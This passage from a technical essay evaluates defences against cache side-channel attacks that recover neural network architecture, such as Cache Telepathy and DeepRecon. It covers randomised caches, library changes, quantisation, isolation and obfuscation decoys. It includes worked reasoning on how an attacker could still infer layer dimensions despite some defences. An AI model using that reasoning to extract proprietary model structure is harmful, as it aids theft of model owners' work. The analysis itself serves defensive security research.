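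*Systematic Evaluation of Randomized Cache Designs against Cache Occupancy* tried to correct for this by running several randomised designs on the same simulated system. The results still depended heavily on the replacement policy of the ordinary cache used for comparison. CEASER-S had 4.3% fewer misses than an ordinary cache using one approximation of least-recently-used replacement, but 9.1% more than an ordinary cache using a different approximation. Mirage had anywhere from almost the same number of misses as the ordinary cache to 8.2% more, because the policy changed the ordinary cache's misses but hardly affected Mirage's. SassCache had 14% to 69% more misses than the ordinary cache.

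The paper assumes that a rise in cache misses causes an equal slowdown. This is too simple, because in hardware tests of CEASER-S and Mirage, the longer wait for every access mattered more than the extra misses.

### Is matrix multiplication like the test programs?

None of the programs in the table is a neural network, and SPEC and PARSEC are doubtful substitutes for one. Their programs range from ones that fit in a private cache to ones too big for the shared cache, but GEMM is unusual because its programmers tuned it to particular cache sizes. A defence that takes away cache space could therefore hurt GEMM more than an average program, while one that only adds delay could hurt it less.

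Yan and colleagues' recording allows a rough estimate of how much the delay would slow the multiplication. After each full oncopy call, the kernel reads a packed block of up to 16,384 lines, which is too big for the recorded machine's second-level cache. The call and its arithmetic take about 900,000 cycles, so the kernel needs a line from the shared cache about every 55 cycles. Mirage's simulated version adds four cycles to each access, so the multiplication would take about 7% longer if the processor had to wait separately for every line. The actual slowdown should be much smaller, because the kernel reads the block in a regular order and the processor can fetch lines in advance. Fetching in advance would do less to offset a lower clock speed, such as Mirage had on the FPGA.

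Losing cache space could have a more abrupt effect if a block no longer fits. Smaller blocks would avoid this but require more data movement. By Goto and van de Geijn's formula, halving both sides of the block reduces the work per number moved from about 205 operations to 102, so the program moves twice as much data for the same arithmetic.

Language models may behave differently. When a model generates one token at a time, it uses each weight about once per token and reads all the other layers' weights before using that one again. If the weights are far bigger than the cache, few will still be cached when the model next needs them. A smaller partition might therefore slow generation very little but slow the processing of a long prompt more. Researchers could measure these effects by running ordinary inference on the existing simulators, without carrying out an attack.

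### Changing the matrix library

The owner of a network could also try to remove the leak in software. They could start with the library, because Cache Telepathy works by counting the blocks that the library processes.

Yan and colleagues reject turning blocking off because it would make cache performance very poor. They also considered removing the alternation between packing and arithmetic that lets the attacker count columns. They say this would make some dimensions slightly harder to recover, but the library would still work in blocks, which the attacker could still count. They give no measurements for either change.

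A third possibility is to keep the block sizes secret, since the attack requires sizes that are public or easy to work out. An owner could build a private version of the library with unusual block sizes. This would probably only delay an attacker who could run the library on matrices of known sizes, as the researchers did to analyse Intel's MKL. Changing the block sizes at random between runs might work better, but it would sometimes use inefficient blocks, and it appears to be untested.

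### Making the matrices smaller

The attack gives only a range for some dimensions when the matrices are small. Yan and colleagues therefore suggest quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits, as a partial defence. They expect it to help mainly in the last few layers of a convolutional network, and not in layers with many filters or large inputs.

Their explanation, that quantisation reduces matrix size, needs qualifying. Quantisation reduces the number of bytes but normally doesn't change the number of rows and columns, which is what the attacker wants to learn. It can help indirectly, because more of the smaller numbers fit in a block, so more layers fall below the size at which the timing step works.

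Even then, the attacker may not lose much information. If numbers shrink from eight bytes to one, a block of the same size in bytes holds eight times as many. Suppose the library made both sides of the block about 2.8 times longer, so that Q rose from 256 to 724. The 56×56 layer has k = 1,152, which would now take two equal passes instead of five. The attacker would know only that k was between 725 and 1,448. Dividing by the layer's 128 input channels gives a range of about 5.7 to 11.3. The only perfect square in that range is 9, so the attacker would still conclude that the filters were 3×3.

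Quantised networks also commonly use different multiplication code, which is a practical obstacle for the attacker but doesn't remove the leak.

### Separating the victim from the attacker

Turning off page sharing stops attacks that reload the victim's library code. An owner can get much the same protection by giving the network a private copy of the library that other users can't read, though this uses some extra memory. Either measure would block DeepRecon and the attack on automatically designed networks, because both use Flush+Reload on the framework's code.

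It would do less against Cache Telepathy, which also works with Prime+Probe. In tests by Yan and colleagues, restricting the attacker to Prime+Probe didn't lengthen the list of candidates with OpenBLAS, but lengthened it greatly with MKL. The protection therefore depends on which library the network uses. The defence also wouldn't stop DeepCache, which Liu and colleagues designed for compiled networks that share no library with the attacker.

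Running the network on a dedicated machine is a more complete defence. If no untrusted program runs on the chip, none can spy through the shared cache, the private caches or the occupancy channel. This needs no new hardware, but untrusted programs are hard to keep out. Yan and colleagues point out that some cloud machine-learning services let customers upload their own code, so an attacker can look like any other customer and the scheduler can't easily separate the two. Reserving whole machines for one customer solves this, though the customer has to pay for any cores it leaves idle.

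The extra cost of a dedicated machine depends on how busy it is. A company that runs its network around the clock on every core pays little extra, while one that answers a few queries an hour would be paying for a server that is mostly idle. A dedicated machine also does not protect against an untrusted program that the owner runs on it, such as a malicious application on a personal laptop.

### Disguising the network

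Obfuscation leaves the cache unchanged but makes the attacker's recording misleading. Hong and colleagues tested two versions against the DeepRecon attack, using ResNet-50. Their tests provide the only direct measurements here of a defence against an attack on network structure, although neither version involves a secure cache.

The first version runs a decoy process that trains a tiny network using the same framework. Flush+Reload shows that a function was called but not which process called it, so the attacker counts the decoy's calls along with the victim's. Without a decoy, DeepRecon's counts were off by a total of 2.9. A decoy with one convolutional layer raised this to 1,282, and one with two convolutional layers, two activations and a merge raised it to 2,211. The average query took 17.88 seconds without a decoy and 23.79 to 26.26 seconds with one, a slowdown of 33% to 47%.

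The researchers consider this a reasonable price, but many services would not. (Nearly 18 seconds is also very slow for one ResNet-50 query, so the percentage might be quite different on a normal server.)

The large error counts also make the protection look stronger than it is. The one-layer decoy contained no ReLU functions, so the attacker still counted 47 of them on average, close to the true 49. In the researchers' own tests, the number of ReLUs was the most useful clue for recognising a network. The larger decoys hid this number too, but the attacker in these tests didn't try to filter out the decoy. An attacker who compared many recordings might be able to separate the two networks, because the decoy repeats the same short sequence of calls while the victim runs through its layers in the same order for every query. Against Cache Telepathy, the decoy's multiplications might also be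 too short to pass as the victim's, since the attacker already discards clusters of the wrong length.

In the second version, the researchers altered the network itself. They added layers whose output has the same dimensions as their input, and split paths containing shortcuts into several separate paths, choosing among them at random. When they disguised the first three of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, the attacker counted about 65 convolutional layers instead of 53. The total error rose to 29 out of 173 operations, and the query took 24.03 seconds, or 34% longer. This is a poor trade-off, because the slowdown is similar to a small decoy's and most of the network remains recognisable. If the slowdown grew in proportion to the number of blocks, disguising all 16 would nearly triple the running time.

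More careful obfuscation might add less overhead. NeurObfuscator, for example, automatically chooses changes that make a network appear to have different layers while still computing the same function. Some other defences made specifically for neural networks protect different hardware. *NeuroPlug* (2024), for instance, is for neural processing units, chips built to run neural networks, so it wouldn't help a network running on an ordinary processor.
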